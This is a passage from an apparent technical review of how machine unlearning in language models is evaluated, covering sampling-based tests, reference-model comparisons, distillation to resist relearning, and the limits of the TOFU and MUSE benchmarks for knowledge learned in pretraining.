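Scholten and colleagues found that a test that uses only a model's most probable answer can miss what sampling would reveal. Suppose a fine-tuned model is asked for the father's occupation and gives the correct answer, "florist", a probability of 0.9. Unlearning lowers that to 0.45 and raises "teacher" to 0.55. The most probable answer is now wrong, but the model still answers correctly in nearly half of samples.

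The opposite error is also possible. If unlearning lowers an answer's probability only from 0.9 to 0.6, that answer remains the most probable, and the test shows no progress.

Sampled answers also need to be compared with those of a reference model, because a model that never learned the father's occupation may still guess it. If the reference model gives "florist" a probability of 0.02, it has a 98% chance of producing the word at least once in 200 answers. Checking only whether the word ever appears would then make both models look like failures. It is more useful to compare the unlearned model's rate of 45% with the reference model's 2%, and a few dozen answers from each would normally be enough to distinguish them.

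Forget quality avoids the problem of relying on a single answer because it uses probabilities. But it checks only six prepared answers per question, so it can miss a correct answer that the model would phrase differently or give only if the question were reworded.

### Matching outputs, then relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when a model's outputs match those of a retrained model almost perfectly. They pretrained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on only the English. They then fine-tuned the first model to give the same next-token probabilities as the reference on both languages, until hardly any difference remained.

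When they trained both models on Korean again, the fine-tuned one learned it much faster. Its weights had evidently kept something useful for Korean that no longer showed in its outputs. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The same pattern appeared in small models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

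This is direct evidence that a language model's outputs can closely match a retrained model's on the tested texts while the two models still differ in an important way. The difference matters mainly when a developer publishes the weights.

The third model's behaviour suggested a remedy. Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a network with random weights to imitate the suppressed model, a process called distillation. The new network copies the suppressed model's behaviour but not its weights. In several tests, it relearned the unwanted ability almost as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data. Results were worse when the initial unlearning had worked badly, as with RMU on arithmetic, which also damaged addition and subtraction.

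Starting from random weights requires a great deal of computation, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the size of the noise. Setting α = 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and α = 1 replaces them entirely with noise. More noise slows relearning but means that more training is needed to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

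These results come from very small models and from unlearning broad abilities whose data made up a large part of the training set. If the same percentages held for a training run that cost $490 million, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, unlearning would cost about $290–390 million. Slow relearning is only one property of a retrained model. Because the new network learns from the outputs of a model that trained on the forget set, it could inherit derived capabilities that the suppression step did not remove.

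### From fine-tuned facts to pretraining data

Maini and colleagues chose fine-tuned facts so that they could control exactly what a model had learned and produce a reference model with little compute. A fact from pretraining may appear in many documents and wordings, some of which nobody has found. The model has usually had much more training since it learned the fact, and other knowledge may depend on that fact. Ren and colleagues conclude that facts added in fine-tuning are easier to control than knowledge from pretraining.

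A method that cannot match the retrained model on TOFU or MUSE is therefore unlikely to match it for a widely repeated fact from pretraining, and success on these easier benchmarks does not show that a method can remove such a fact. But a private detail that appeared once in pretraining might be easier to remove than a TOFU fact, because Maini and colleagues trained their models on the 4,000 question-answer pairs five times, and the models learned many answers almost word for word. Path dependence further complicates the comparison. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, models usually forgot most slowly what they had learned last, and TOFU's forget set is always part of the last training stage.

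For pretraining data, researchers have to use a substitute for the retrained model, such as the smaller retrained models Yoon and colleagues suggest. Lee, Foote and colleagues pretrained small models of this kind, but they removed half of the training data, so their results are weak evidence about removing one person's web page.

Held-out text is another possible substitute. In MUSE, the attack could not distinguish deleted news articles from held-out ones when run on the retrained model, and Lee and colleagues expect an AUC of about 0.5 whenever the two sets come from the same distribution. A developer who has set aside a random sample of similar documents could check for an AUC near 0.5 without retraining. But she has to set the documents aside before pretraining and keep copies of them out of the training data. If the held-out documents are newer than the deleted ones or cover other subjects,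 the attack may separate them for that reason alone. A ruined model can also easily produce an AUC of 0.5, so this check would not show that the model otherwise behaves like a retrained one.

A model that predates a document can help estimate how much of the document's content can be guessed, much as Phi-1.5 did for the invented authors. If the older model answers 30% of questions about a news event correctly, a score of 30% after unlearning doesn't show that unlearning failed. But the older model, like an early checkpoint, also lacks later material from the retain set, including other reports of the same event, so a properly retrained model might well score higher.
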